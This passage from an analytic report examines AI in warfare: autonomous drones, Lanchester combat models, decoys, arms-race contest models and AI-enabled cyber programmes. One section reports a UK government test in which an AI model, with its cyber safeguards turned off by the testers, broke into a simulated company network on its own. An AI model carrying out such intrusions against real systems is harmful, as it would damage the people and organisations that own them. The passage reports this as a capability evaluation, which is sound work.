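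Ukrainian companies now sell several kinds of autonomous software. Some of it recognises and classifies targets, and some steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight, as in the demonstration that Scharre watched. Other systems navigate by comparing camera images with a map or by tracking the drone's movements. Swarming, in which drones coordinate, is less advanced, and the head of one Ukrainian drone company called its progress "overstated" in January 2026.

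In August 2026 Steckler wrote that every unmanned system still needed at least one human pilot. That may already be out of date for Russia, given the designs Kryzhanivska described in December. But a design that can strike without an operator may not do so reliably or in large numbers.

Small drones are seriously limited by their size. They can carry only a light computer and battery, and the best object-detection models that run on such hardware perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Models that reason about what they see run too slowly on board for battlefield use. Comparing the ground with satellite images works best from high altitude, and small attack drones fly low. Extra sensors would help, but they add weight and use power. Steckler expects large aircraft, such as the unmanned wingmen that companies are developing for fighter jets, to overcome these limits much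 sooner.

Steckler relies on a March 2025 CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The increase is impressive, but the estimate is not very recent. A drone that reaches its target also may not destroy it, and the precision of these strikes was still low.

At the middle of each range, 100 drones would produce 15 arrivals without the software and 75 with it. An army could get five times as many arrivals, or it could keep the 15 and send only 20 drones. Ukraine seems to have chosen more arrivals. It was using about 9,000 drones a day in late 2025, trained more than 50,000 drone pilots that year and kept recruiting. So far, guidance software seems to complement drones and pilots more than it replaces them. However, the war's enormous demand for drones could hide some substitution, and the software still can't do most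 of a pilot's job.

These figures also depend on what the analyst compares the AI-guided drone with. Both armies fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, so jamming can't cut them off from their pilots. Where a unit could use such a drone, AI adds only its advantage over the cable, which may be much smaller than its advantage over an unprotected radio drone. Autonomy should be worth more over the Pacific, where a drone launched from a ship can't trail a cable far enough, but the United States has struggled there. Manson reports that Maven's developers adapted its software to recognise Chinese destroyers from drones, but the effort partly failed because the software was so hard to install on many different aircraft.

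### What slows adoption, and what a major war would change

If other inputs limit what AI can do, how fast an army changes those inputs matters as much as how fast models improve. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to changing them into eight groups. He expects that a total war against an equally strong opponent would weaken most of these obstacles but would not quickly solve the technical, industrial and integration problems.

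| Barrier | An example from Steckler | What a major war would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry powerful computers | Speed up research, without a quick solution |
| Culture | The Army spent about a decade pairing helicopters with an ageing drone that units often left behind | Reduce it sharply |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Reduce it sharply |
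| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Reduce it |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Bring money, but not new suppliers overnight |
| Testing | An unmanned Navy helicopter took six years from first flight to clearance | Shorten it, at some risk to soldiers |
| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis | Leave much of it in place |
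| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait an hour for permission to fire | Shorten the wait, but keep commanders responsible |

Ukraine's experience supports the idea that danger weakens bureaucracy. It cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But its soldiers can throw away a cheap drone that doesn't work, which no air force could do with an expensive aircraft.

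Removing a barrier such as testing can also slow adoption. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its main testing office by nearly 74%. The warship captain in the table delayed the update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat, and less testing would hardly have helped. Steckler would modernise testing and oversight rather than abolish them, partly because soldiers won't rely on systems they don't trust.

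Some weapons reach combat faster than most. SpektreWorks, a company that may have as few as fifteen employees, won a contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, and the US military was using it in combat less than a year later. The design already existed and needed no breakthrough in autonomy, so this is better evidence about manufacturing than about AI.

### What Chinese military writers say about integration

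Many of Steckler's examples concern American institutions, but Chinese military writers don't seem to think China has avoided the same problems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that journals linked to China's armed forces published between January 2024 and July 2025. The Chinese writers complain of too little real-world data, particularly for underwater operations and complex air combat. They propose collecting more, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that can learn from fewer examples.

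They also worry about officers' skills. For years the Chinese military has used the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle with tasks such as assessing a situation or making their own operational decisions. With AI, commanders must also ask a model suitable questions and recognise its mistakes. Some writers fear that officers will see only the options a model selects. Others warn that an enemy could feed the software false signals, exploit hidden flaws or attack the computing centres and power plants it relies on.

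Some of these worries are old. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* used 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 to describe the difficulties Chinese defence experts saw in developing and using military AI. Journal articles are an imperfect guide to what armed forces do, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and researchers everywhere have an incentive to describe problems they want funding to solve. But the complaints closely resemble American ones, which makes it less likely that the need for data and skilled people comes only from Pentagon bureaucracy.

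China and the United States probably have different weaknesses. China has an enormous drone industry and supplies many of the parts that American manufacturers need, but the United States has used AI in combat far more in recent years.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence that AI and weapons are useful together is fairly easy to find. By May 2022 an American army corps was using Maven to help find Russian targets and was passing their locations to Ukraine, sending 70 on some days and 267 on one day. Kraus writes that these targets became easier to hit after the United States supplied HIMARS rocket launchers. But the formula predicts this kind of mutual benefit at every elasticity considered so far, so an analyst can't use this case to determine whether the scarce input limits the combined result.

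A sharper test is to improve the software while keeping the conventional force, F, fixed at 1. Suppose state A's targeting layer, I, improves in line with the American official's figures, from 100 processed targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. The value of I rises from 1 to 10, as in the earlier example, and then to 50.

| Elasticity | M at 100 a day | M at 1,000 a day | M at 5,000 a day | Gain from the last step |
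|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 124% |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 16.3 | 276% |

The Pentagon could see which row is closest by comparing successful strikes per available aircraft before and after it added Claude, in periods with similar missions and plenty of worthwhile targets. A gain of around 8% would be evidence of strong complementarity, and the military would be processing targets faster than aircraft could hit them. If strikes more than doubled with the same aircraft and missiles, complementarity would be weak and A could replace a good deal of conventional force with software.

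Spending is another, slower test of the elasticity. As in the earlier budget example, when AI gets cheaper, its share of an efficient army's spending should fall only if the elasticity is below 1. The Pentagon's latest request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, according to Kraus, out of a proposed total of $1.5 trillion. One year's share can't show whether the elasticity is below 1, especially when the total would be about 50% larger than the year before. An analyst would need several years of prices and budgets, and would have to separate purchases that made military sense from those that Congress or a contractor wanted.

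## Comparing cheap numbers with expensive quality

This report has so far treated conventional force, F, as a single number, but an army can get the same F from a few excellent weapons or many mediocre ones. AI could favour either choice, since it can make an expensive jet deadlier or replace the pilot of a cheap drone. Analysts usually start with a combat model dating from the First World War, which shows how much better an outnumbered side's weapons must be to compensate.

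### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the model in 1916. Suppose state A has x aircraft and state B has y. Each of A's aircraft destroys a of B's per hour, and each of B's destroys b of A's. In the version for aimed fire, which *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) sets out in similar symbols, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

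rate of change of x = −by

rate of change of y = −ax

Multiply the first equation by ax and the second by by. Both right-hand sides become −abxy, so ax² and by² shrink at the same speed, and the difference between them never changes:

ax² − by² = constant

A side's score is the quality of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number, and the side that starts with the larger score still has aircraft when the other side has none. Doubling the number of aircraft quadruples the score because the side fires twice as much and the enemy has twice as many targets to destroy. Doubling their quality only doubles the score because it doubles the side's fire without adding targets.

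The law depends on strong assumptions. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) specifies that the two forces are exposed to each other, every unit can target the enemy directly, and neither side gets reinforcements. The equations also assume that no one fires at aircraft that are already down, and they leave out chance.

### Three hundred jets against 950 drones

In January 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. In it Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports their example of 300 autonomous jets with a 9-to-1 advantage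 in quality fighting 950 simpler drones.

The jets score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones score 1 × 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. The number of drones left is the square root of the difference, about 300.

ScienceBlog describes the jets as able to kill nine enemies for every jet lost, but in this model that is true only when the two sides have equal numbers. Against 950 drones, the jets start by destroying fewer than three for each jet they lose. ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins "every time" is also too strong. If the jets' advantage were 11 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, they would win with about 90 jets left, and nobody can measure the quality of an untested aircraft precisely enough to tell those two ratios apart.

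The figure of nine comes from the study's estimate that in 1945 Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly a 9-to-1 advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have matched the jets, since three is the square root of nine, and any more would have beaten them. Heitzenrater and colleagues suggest that nine is probably about as large an advantage as anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent, which is a lot to conclude from one pair of aircraft. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses a 27-to-1 advantage for the American F-22 over Chinese aircraft. Even then, China could win with a little more than five times as many aircraft.

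The drones also have to arrive together. If B sends two waves of 475, each wave scores only about 226,000, and the jets defeat both and still have about 200 aircraft left. A large force of cheap drones therefore needs good coordination, which may be one of AI's more important contributions.

### When numbers count only once

Suppose instead that the aircraft fight a series of one-on-one duels, and that B loses nine drones for every jet it shoots down, however many other drones are waiting to fight. Under Lanchester's linear law, which covers this case, strength is quality multiplied by numbers, not numbers squared. The jets' strength is 2,700 and the drones' is 950, so the jets win and have about 190 left.

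The linear law also describes unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling a wood where enemy troops are hiding. With more troops in the wood, more of the shells hit someone, which cancels the protection that numbers gave under the square law. *Lanchester combat models* adds that the effect of unaimed fire falls as the enemy spreads out. If B's drones spread over three times the area, the jets' score would drop from 2,700 to 900, and the drones would narrowly win.

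One side may be able to aim while the other can't. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes this case for an attacker who fires at an area and a defender who aims. The last two rows of the table apply this case to the jets and drones, assuming each side starts out destroying aircraft as fast as it did in the square-law battle.

| How the aircraft fight | Winner | Aircraft left |
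|---|---|---|
| Both sides aim, and everyone can engage | Drones | About 300 |
| One-on-one duels | Jets | About 190 |
| Only the drones can aim | Drones | About 520 |
| Only the jets can aim | Jets | About 130 |

The aircraft are the same in every row, so the result depends on the assumption about which aircraft can see and reach which opponents. An analyst who reports that the drones win should also state that assumption.

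Which law fits depends on whether a unit that has destroyed its target can immediately find another, and whether most of the larger force can get within range at once. Exercises can test this. If the jets destroy nine drones for each jet lost at equal numbers, then under the square law that ratio should fall to four and a half when drones outnumber them two to one, and to three at three to one, while under the law for duels it should stay at nine. Records of past battles are a weaker test because terrain, surprise and numbers all vary between battles.

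Sometimes neither law applies. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that an operator flying one small drone at a time can attack an American M1A2 tank six times before the tank gets close enough to shoot back. Until then, only the operator can attack, which violates the square law's first assumption that the two forces are exposed to each other.

Davis, a US Army colonel, also notes that missiles and drones arrive in salvos, whereas Lanchester was thinking of continuous gunfire. The naval officer Wayne Hughes wrote a model for salvos. The number of ships a fleet loses is the number of accurate missiles that get past its defences, divided by the number of hits needed to disable a ship. If five ships can each stop ten missiles, and two hits disable a ship, a salvo of 50 does no damage but a salvo of 60 disables the whole fleet. Hughes had set out to show that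 navies should concentrate on fewer, more capable ships, but he concluded that they should have more ships, each less capable.

Davis thinks both models apply in Ukraine, at different moments. Troops have to spread out while enemy drones can find them, then gather quickly to take a position, and spread out again. That seems to describe the fighting better than either model alone, but it makes a single score for an army hard to produce.

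### What cheaper aircraft change

Larger forces cost more money, so a defence ministry needs to compare forces with the same budget. According to ScienceBlog, Heitzenrater and colleagues estimate that a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie costs 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. The robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force could store it for years like a missile.

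At that price ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 jets, so B wins the square-law battle while spending about a third less than A. The lower spending is the new part of the study's argument. A side that relied on numbers used to have to spend more in total, because lower-quality crewed aircraft were not cheap enough to offset the number needed.

The expensive aircraft costs 4.7 times as much as the cheap one. For equal budgets, it therefore has to be more than 4.7 times as good under the linear law, and more than 22 times as good (4.7 squared) under the square law.

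| Quality advantage of the expensive aircraft | Better purchase under the linear law | Better purchase under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4.7 | Cheap | Cheap |
| Between 4.7 and 22 | Expensive | Cheap |
| More than 22 | Expensive | Expensive |

A ninefold quality advantage falls in the middle row, so the case for buying drones depends on the square law. That case also combines a quality ratio from 1945 with a price ratio for two different modern aircraft. Nobody has shown that a J-20 is nine times as good as a Valkyrie. The purchase price also leaves out bases, repairs and the cost of getting short-range aircraft to a distant war.

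Still, the price ratio is squared, which is a strong argument for cheap weapons, especially if their price keeps falling. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND publication, that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. This would work only if the United States could build them faster than its opponent. That is doubtful against China, which makes many of the parts that American drone companies use. Davis asks what will happen when China starts mass-producing military drones.

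### What an interceptor is worth

People often judge air defence by comparing the price of the attacking weapon with the price of the missile that stops it. Davis gives an extreme example from the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking ships. An American SM-3 interceptor costs more than $15 million and a Houthi drone costs between $2,000 and $20,000, so the interceptor costs at least 750 times as much. But the SM-3 is designed to hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and ships use cheaper missiles and guns against drones, so the real ratio is less extreme, though still bad for the defender.

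Even when an interceptor costs 750 times as much as a drone, whether to fire it depends on the damage the drone is likely to do. Suppose a $20,000 drone has a 10% chance of doing $500 million of damage to a warship. The expected damage is $50 million, so a $15 million interceptor that will probably stop the drone is a good buy. If the same drone is heading for a $1 million warehouse, the defender should use something cheaper or accept the hit.

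The defender also has to consider what else it could use each interceptor for. Suppose defender A has 1,000 interceptors and makes 50 a month, while attacker B sends 100 drones a month and A fires two interceptors at each. A's stock shrinks by 150 a month and runs out in less than seven months. If A doubled production, the stock would still last only ten months. If cheap interceptor drones stopped 60 of the 100 attackers each month, the stock would last almost three years, even without extra production. Price matters in this example mainly because it limits how many interceptors A can buy in advance and how quickly it can replace them.

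The war with Iran used up about half of the American stock of Patriot interceptors, so for an American planner thinking about China, factory output over the next few years probably matters more than the price ratio in any single engagement.

In Ukraine, cheap weapons have also changed the attacker's costs. Davis calculates that an army can build more than 130 small attack drones for the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile. If one in ten succeeds, the army gets 13 successful attacks. This comparison favors the Javelin by assuming it never misses, but it leaves out the cost of the drone pilots' time and training.

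Production figures can also mislead. Davis reports that a single Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 drones a month, while the United States makes 50,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells. But few drones could lift one of those shells, and drones can't replace artillery when an army needs to hit a place very hard at once. Davis also reports that Ukraine can afford to make about four million drones a year. In late 2025 it was using 9,000 a day, which comes to more than three million a year.

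Ukraine also uses drones to ram or shoot down other drones, at a fraction of the price of a conventional air-defence missile. If such interceptors become reliable, the cost ratio could move back towards the defender, so attackers' current price advantage may not last. The effect on the offence-defence balance (how hard it is to take something by force compared with holding it) depends partly on what rivals buy in response.

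The Houthi attacks on shipping show another problem with comparing weapons one by one. Davis writes that the United States spent $5 billion in a year without measurably reducing the extra $200 billion that the attacks had cost world shipping. Most of that loss came from shipowners changing their routes because they feared a drone might hit their ships, rather than from actual hits. A defender could therefore shoot down nearly every drone at an acceptable price and still fail to reopen a sea lane.

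### Command and computer networks

Heitzenrater and colleagues expect armies to keep dividing command between levels, even when hundreds of drones must arrive together, rather than have one AI commander run the whole battle. Senior commanders would set aims and local units would decide how to achieve them. In ScienceBlog's account, this is because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't, and faster thinking at either level doesn't remove the difference. A jammed radio link makes the difference larger. The argument is convincing as long as communications are unreliable, but an army with secure links to all its drones could centralise much more than armies do today.

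A cheap force also depends heavily on its software. If all 950 drones run the same program, one flaw could disable all of them. The study's view of cyber defence is fairly optimistic. Defenders now have to protect millions of lines of code in which an attacker needs only one vulnerability, but AI could help them remove flaws before anyone uses the software. However, attackers could also target security software that runs on AI, and an intruder who took control of it could reach the rest of the network. Armies also keep old systems for decades, so attackers will probably benefit from AI before better code reaches every radar and aircraft.

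### Hiding from better sensors

The table of four battles showed that the winner depends on who can aim, and aiming depends on finding the enemy. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argued that the technologies of misdirection were winning, although many people expect AI to make hiding almost impossible by combining satellite pictures, radar and intercepted signals. The 2026 study agrees with Geist and Blumenthal, but it is not independent support because Geist is one of its seven authors.

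According to ScienceBlog, the study's central idea is "fog of war machines", AI systems that manage deception across a whole force. They would direct physical and electronic decoys, produce false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and let the enemy see some real units at moments chosen to confuse it. Past deceptions often depended on gifted amateurs, but software could make deception routine.

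Suppose B has 10 real missile launchers and 190 decoys. A's software flags 90% of the real launchers but also 10% of the decoys. Only 9 of the 28 targets on its list are real, so about two-thirds of A's missiles will hit decoys. A then improves the software until it flags only 2% of the decoys. The list shrinks to about 13 targets, most of them real. If B responds by tripling its decoys, the list grows to about 20, and more than half are fake again. The result depends on whether A can improve its software more cheaply than B can make decoys, and on how many missiles A can spare.

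Good decoys are becoming more expensive. In the Second World War an American deception unit, the Ghost Army, could fool the Germans with inflatable tanks. Davis notes that a fake tank now also has to disturb the ground, give off the right heat and produce the right electronic signals. Real tanks are hard to hide because they too show up in several kinds of data at once, unlike a single mobile phone in a city. Better sensors therefore seem to hurt large, expensive weapons more than small, cheap ones, which is another reason to favour quantity over quality.

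The study also gives a mathematical reason to expect uncertainty to continue. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. Suppose three sensors each detect ten objects, and software must work out which detections belong to the same object. There are about 13 trillion ways to match them. Computers can match two long lists efficiently, but the general problem is hard with three or more.

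This argument is weaker than it first appears because NP-hardness concerns worst cases and exact answers, while a commander can often manage with a good approximation. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve, with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). The refutation weakens hardness arguments of this kind. But P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can be solved quickly, remains open, and no algorithm can recover data that the sensors never collected.

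Missing data is the better reason to expect uncertainty to last. If a decoy and a real launcher look identical to every sensor A has, more computing won't help A tell them apart. A would need a different sensor, a closer look or a spy.

The war in Ukraine provides evidence both for and against the idea that forces can no longer hide. In 2023 Ukraine's commander, General Valery Zaluzhny, attributed the deadlock at the front to each army seeing everything the other did. Davis reports that artillery batteries have cut their response time to enemy guns to 30 seconds. Yet Defense.info's *Strategic Assessment* describes how, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases across several time zones with 117 cheap drones hidden in commercial trucks, which Russia had not detected among its ordinary traffic.

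An analyst should therefore estimate the chance of detection separately for each kind of target and each place. Detecting a tank column near the front is very different from detecting a truck on a motorway. Mobile nuclear launchers are different again, because even a small chance of missing one could matter enormously. The estimate determines which of Lanchester's equations to use. An army that learns to hide its drones may gain more than it would by buying several hundred extra.

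## Working out how rivals' arms spending responds

Better software, cheap drones and good decoys help state A less if state B responds to them. To predict that response, an analyst needs a model in which each side chooses its spending while expecting the other to do the same.

Economists usually start with a contest success function, a formula that converts the military efforts of two sides, A and B, into each side's chance of winning. In the simplest version, which Gordon Tullock proposed in 1967, A's chance is x/(x + y), where x is A's spending and y is B's. If A spends twice as much as B, it wins two times in three.

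A and B still dispute a strip of territory worth 100, but they could negotiate instead of fighting. If both know the odds and would lose equally from a war, A might get a share of x/(x + y), so the same formula can describe bargaining power. Both sides pay for their weapons whether or not they fight.

### How much to spend against a given rival

A's expected gain is 100x/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending adds 100y/(x + y)² to the first term, so A should keep spending until that falls to 1, the cost of the unit. This gives A's best response to any level of spending by B:

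x = √(100y) − y

| B spends | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best response | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 16 | 0 |

Until B's spending reaches 25, A responds to increases in it by spending more, so B's purchases are strategic complements to A's. Beyond 25, A responds by spending less, because the prize is no longer worth the cost of keeping up, and B's purchases become strategic substitutes.

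B has the same formula, and both sides give their best response only when each spends 25. Each then has an even chance of winning and keeps 25 on average, after paying for its weapons. If they disarmed and split the strip, each would keep 50. Kanniainen (2018), in *Cyber Technology and the Arms Race*, derives the same equilibrium and explains that they don't disarm because neither can commit to staying unarmed, and either could take the whole strip from an unarmed neighbour.

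In this model, equal rivals barely react to small changes in each other's spending. If both spend 25 and B raises its spending to 30, A's best response is to cut its own to 24.8. Unequal rivals react more. The state that is ahead wants to spend more when its rival is catching up, and the state that is behind wants to spend less when the leader pulls further away.

Suppose a new chip factory on the strip makes it worth 200 to A, while it is still worth 100 to B. A raises its spending to 44.4, and B cuts its own to 22.2. If the strip becomes worth 200 to both, each spends 50. AI can therefore intensify an arms race by giving states more to fight over, even if it doesn't improve their weapons.

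### Three ways to add AI

If AI doubles the effectiveness of each side's spending, A's chance becomes 2x/(2x + 2y), which is the same as before. Neither side then has a reason to change its budget.

If only A has the AI, its chance of winning is 2x/(2x + y). Both sides spend 22.2, and A wins two times in three. B spends less because each unit of spending achieves less against a better opponent, and A can spend less because B is weaker. When B catches up, both go back to spending 25.

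AI could also make contests more decisive, so that a given lead in spending improves the odds more. If we represent this by raising x and y to the power 1.5, a state that spends twice as much as its rival wins 74% of the time instead of 67%. Each side then spends 37.5, because falling behind is more dangerous.

| Case | Each side spends | A's chance of winning | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
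| No AI | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| AI doubles both sides' effectiveness | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Only A has the AI | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| AI makes contests more decisive | 37.5 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the exponent for a future war between major powers. Lanchester's square law suggests that software that lets a whole swarm fight at once could raise the exponent. Such software may therefore intensify an arms race more than software that improves every aircraft on both sides equally.

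The third row shows how military budgets can mislead. If A's AI made its forces five times as effective, rather than twice as effective, each side would spend only 13.9, and A would win five times in six. The rivalry would look calm because B had little hope of competing. When B caught up, both budgets would rise by 80%, and newspapers would probably report a new arms race, although the two sides would only have returned to where they started.

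### What it costs to keep up

So far we have assumed the AI is free. Now suppose it costs 10 to develop and install, and each side can see whether the other has it before setting the rest of its budget.

If B has no AI, buying AI raises what A keeps from 25 to 44.4, a gain of 19.4 before paying for the AI. If B already has AI, buying it raises what A keeps from 11.1 to 25, a gain of 13.9. Both gains are larger than the AI's cost of 10, so A buys it whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 15 instead of 25, at the same odds as before.

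Buying AI can therefore harm both sides even when it doesn't change the rest of their spending. If the price were between 13.9 and 19.4, only one side would buy, because matching a rival's AI would cost more than it was worth. Above 19.4, neither would buy. A drop in price to below 13.9 could thus end one side's monopoly and leave both paying for AI that gives neither an advantage.

### Disabling an army before the war

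Kanniainen adds cyber weapons to the contest and treats them as complements to conventional ones. Each country first pays for weapons and a cyber programme. The programme succeeds with a fixed probability, and only the country that runs it learns the result. A country that succeeds can disable part of its enemy's forces, and the two then fight with what is left. Cyber weapons can't capture territory, so a country still needs conventional forces to win the war.

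He also makes the cost of war depend on the enemy's strength, since a stronger enemy does more damage. When that cost is low and both programmes succeed equally, the losses cancel out and each side spends 25 on conventional weapons, as before. When only A's programme succeeds and disables half of B's force, both spend 22.2 and A wins two times in three, the same results as if AI had doubled A's effectiveness.

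Disabling the last part of an enemy's force raises a country's chance of winning the most. If A and B spend equally on conventional forces, disabling half of B's force raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 67%, and disabling the rest raises it to 100%. Kanniainen concludes that a country likely to get ahead has a strong incentive to invest, and might even aim to disable its rival's entire force.

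His results for costly wars are much less convincing. Suppose that a war costs each side three times what its enemy spent on weapons. Kanniainen argues that both sides would then cut their spending to 12.5, the level at which the expected gain from war falls to zero, and that access to cyber weapons would raise this level. He checks that neither side would want to spend less, but not whether one would want to spend more. If B spends 12.5, A can spend 22.9, win 65% of the time and come out about 4 ahead after paying for the war. So 12.5 each is not an equilibrium, and he hasn't proved that cyber weapons increase arming when war is costly.

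The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of one-sided success. According to the abstract, one-sided success intensifies the arms race when war is costly, but according to Proposition 3, it reduces conventional spending whether the cost of war is high or low. The proof covers only the low-cost case.

### When a cyber advantage makes a first strike attractive

A country whose programme has succeeded may want to strike before the enemy's programme catches up. Kanniainen finds that such a country is more likely to strike when programmes rarely succeed, because the enemy probably has nothing to hit back with.

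His test for striking is whether the expected gain from war is above zero. This is too easy to pass, because peace usually has value as well. Suppose A would get half the strip, worth 50, if it did nothing. A's losses from fighting would normally be 20, but disabling half of B's force reduces them to 10. Attacking is then worth 56.7 (66.7 − 10) if B has no working cyber weapon, and 40 (50 − 10) if B has one and retaliates in kind.

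Under Kanniainen's test, A attacks however likely B is to be able to retaliate, because A's payoff is above zero either way. But attacking is better for A than an even split only if the chance that B can retaliate is below 40%. His main point still holds after this correction, but one-sided success leads to a strike less often than he suggests.

A could also demand two-thirds of the strip by threatening to attack. Kanniainen leaves out such bargaining, which would be difficult because A could hardly prove it had the weapon without helping B counter it.

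### How the UK cyber tests bear on this

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) described a test that makes some of these assumptions look more realistic. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in. It then asked OpenAI's models to find a way through on their own.

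Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

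These results matter most for two numbers in Kanniainen's model, the cost of a cyber programme and its chance of success. He assumed that costs rise steeply as a programme grows and that success is uncertain. Attacks on this network, which had no defenders, were cheap and regularly succeeded. But real targets may be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the earlier AI model, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

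The tests don't show how much of an army an intrusion would disable. An intruder who can take over a company's computers can't necessarily ground an air force, and military radars and missiles often run on separate networks. The figure of one half in the example is therefore still a guess.

How long one side keeps its advantage also matters. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, on an older simulated attack with 32 steps, the institute found that models anyone can download were about seven months behind the leading closed models. If a similar gap applied to armed forces, A might have only a few months before B could respond in kind. A short lead limits what A can gain from waiting, which gives it a reason to act quickly. B could use the same months to find and fix its own flaws.

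### When equal improvements don't cancel out

Doubling both sides' effectiveness changes nothing in Tullock's formula because only their ratio matters. But attack and defence are different tasks, and equal progress at both may favour one of them.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) argues that when both sides invest more, the attacker may benefit at first and the defender later. Suppose, for example, that a military network has 100 unknown software flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed.

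| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Equal improvements help the attacker from 10% to 50% and the defender after that. So even if AI makes attacks easier today, better AI may not. But the example assumes that the defender repairs flaws immediately, which armed forces with decades-old equipment can't do.

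*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models AI in cyber conflict in more detail, and also has the two sides react differently to each other's spending. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and learns to evade the defender's AI, and the attacker gains more from this learning when there is more defensive AI. As the defender spends more, the attacker therefore spends more at first, then less once defence is so strong that further attacks aren't worthwhile. The defender always spends more when the attacker does.

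As long as the attacker's AI doesn't erode the defences too quickly, the two sides still settle at one level of spending, though that level can be high.

Bono also finds that spending on shared warnings can matter more than adding defences to each system separately. An attacker who can choose among many systems forces the defender to divide its effort among them. If detecting an attack on one system helps protect all the others, the number of systems no longer gives the attacker an advantage. For a military, this may mean that money is better spent on getting its services to share data about intrusions than on buying each of them better software. Bono also argues that separate organisations will share too little and buy too much protection for themselves, which is plausible but goes beyond what he proves.

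### Choosing whether to attack as well as how much to arm

In the basic contest, spending more raises a state's chance of winning the prize. States also arm to deter attacks, and the amount they need depends on how tempting an attack would be. Fearon's 2018 article *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* models states that choose both how much to arm and whether to attack. He looks for the conditions under which each side can arm enough to keep the peace.

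In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe add wars to this framework and ask what happens when attacking becomes easier. In their model, two identical states decide how much to arm and whether to fight. War eliminates the loser, so the winner no longer needs an army. The winner also takes the loser's territory and whatever the two states were disputing.

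That last assumption makes peace expensive by comparison. In their simplest model, even certain victory isn't worth having if

c > g/2 + d(l + a)

where c is the yearly cost left by the war, g is the yearly value of the disputed issue, l is the value of ruling the rival's territory, a is yearly arms spending, and d is the weight a state puts on the future. Suppose each state has a yearly income of 100, the issue is worth 20, neither wants the other's territory and d is 0.9. If each spends 10 a year on arms, certain victory is unattractive when war costs more than 19 a year. If each spends 30, war has to cost more than 37. A heavier arms burden can deter an attack by making victory less likely, but it also gives each side more to gain from ending the rivalry by force.

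The main result is that the two states' welfare follows a U shape as attacking becomes easier. When defence is very strong, both can live in peace with small armies. As attacking gets easier, they need larger armies to deter each other, so peace becomes more expensive. Past some point, deterrence fails and they fight.

If attack then improves further, rivals are somewhat better off than in the middle of the range. They spend less on arms because attacking first matters more than having a slightly larger army, and their wars are shorter because attacks are more likely to be decisive. Bressler and colleagues compare this with Japan, where more than a century of civil war ended after new weapons and military organisation let a few leaders conquer and hold large areas.

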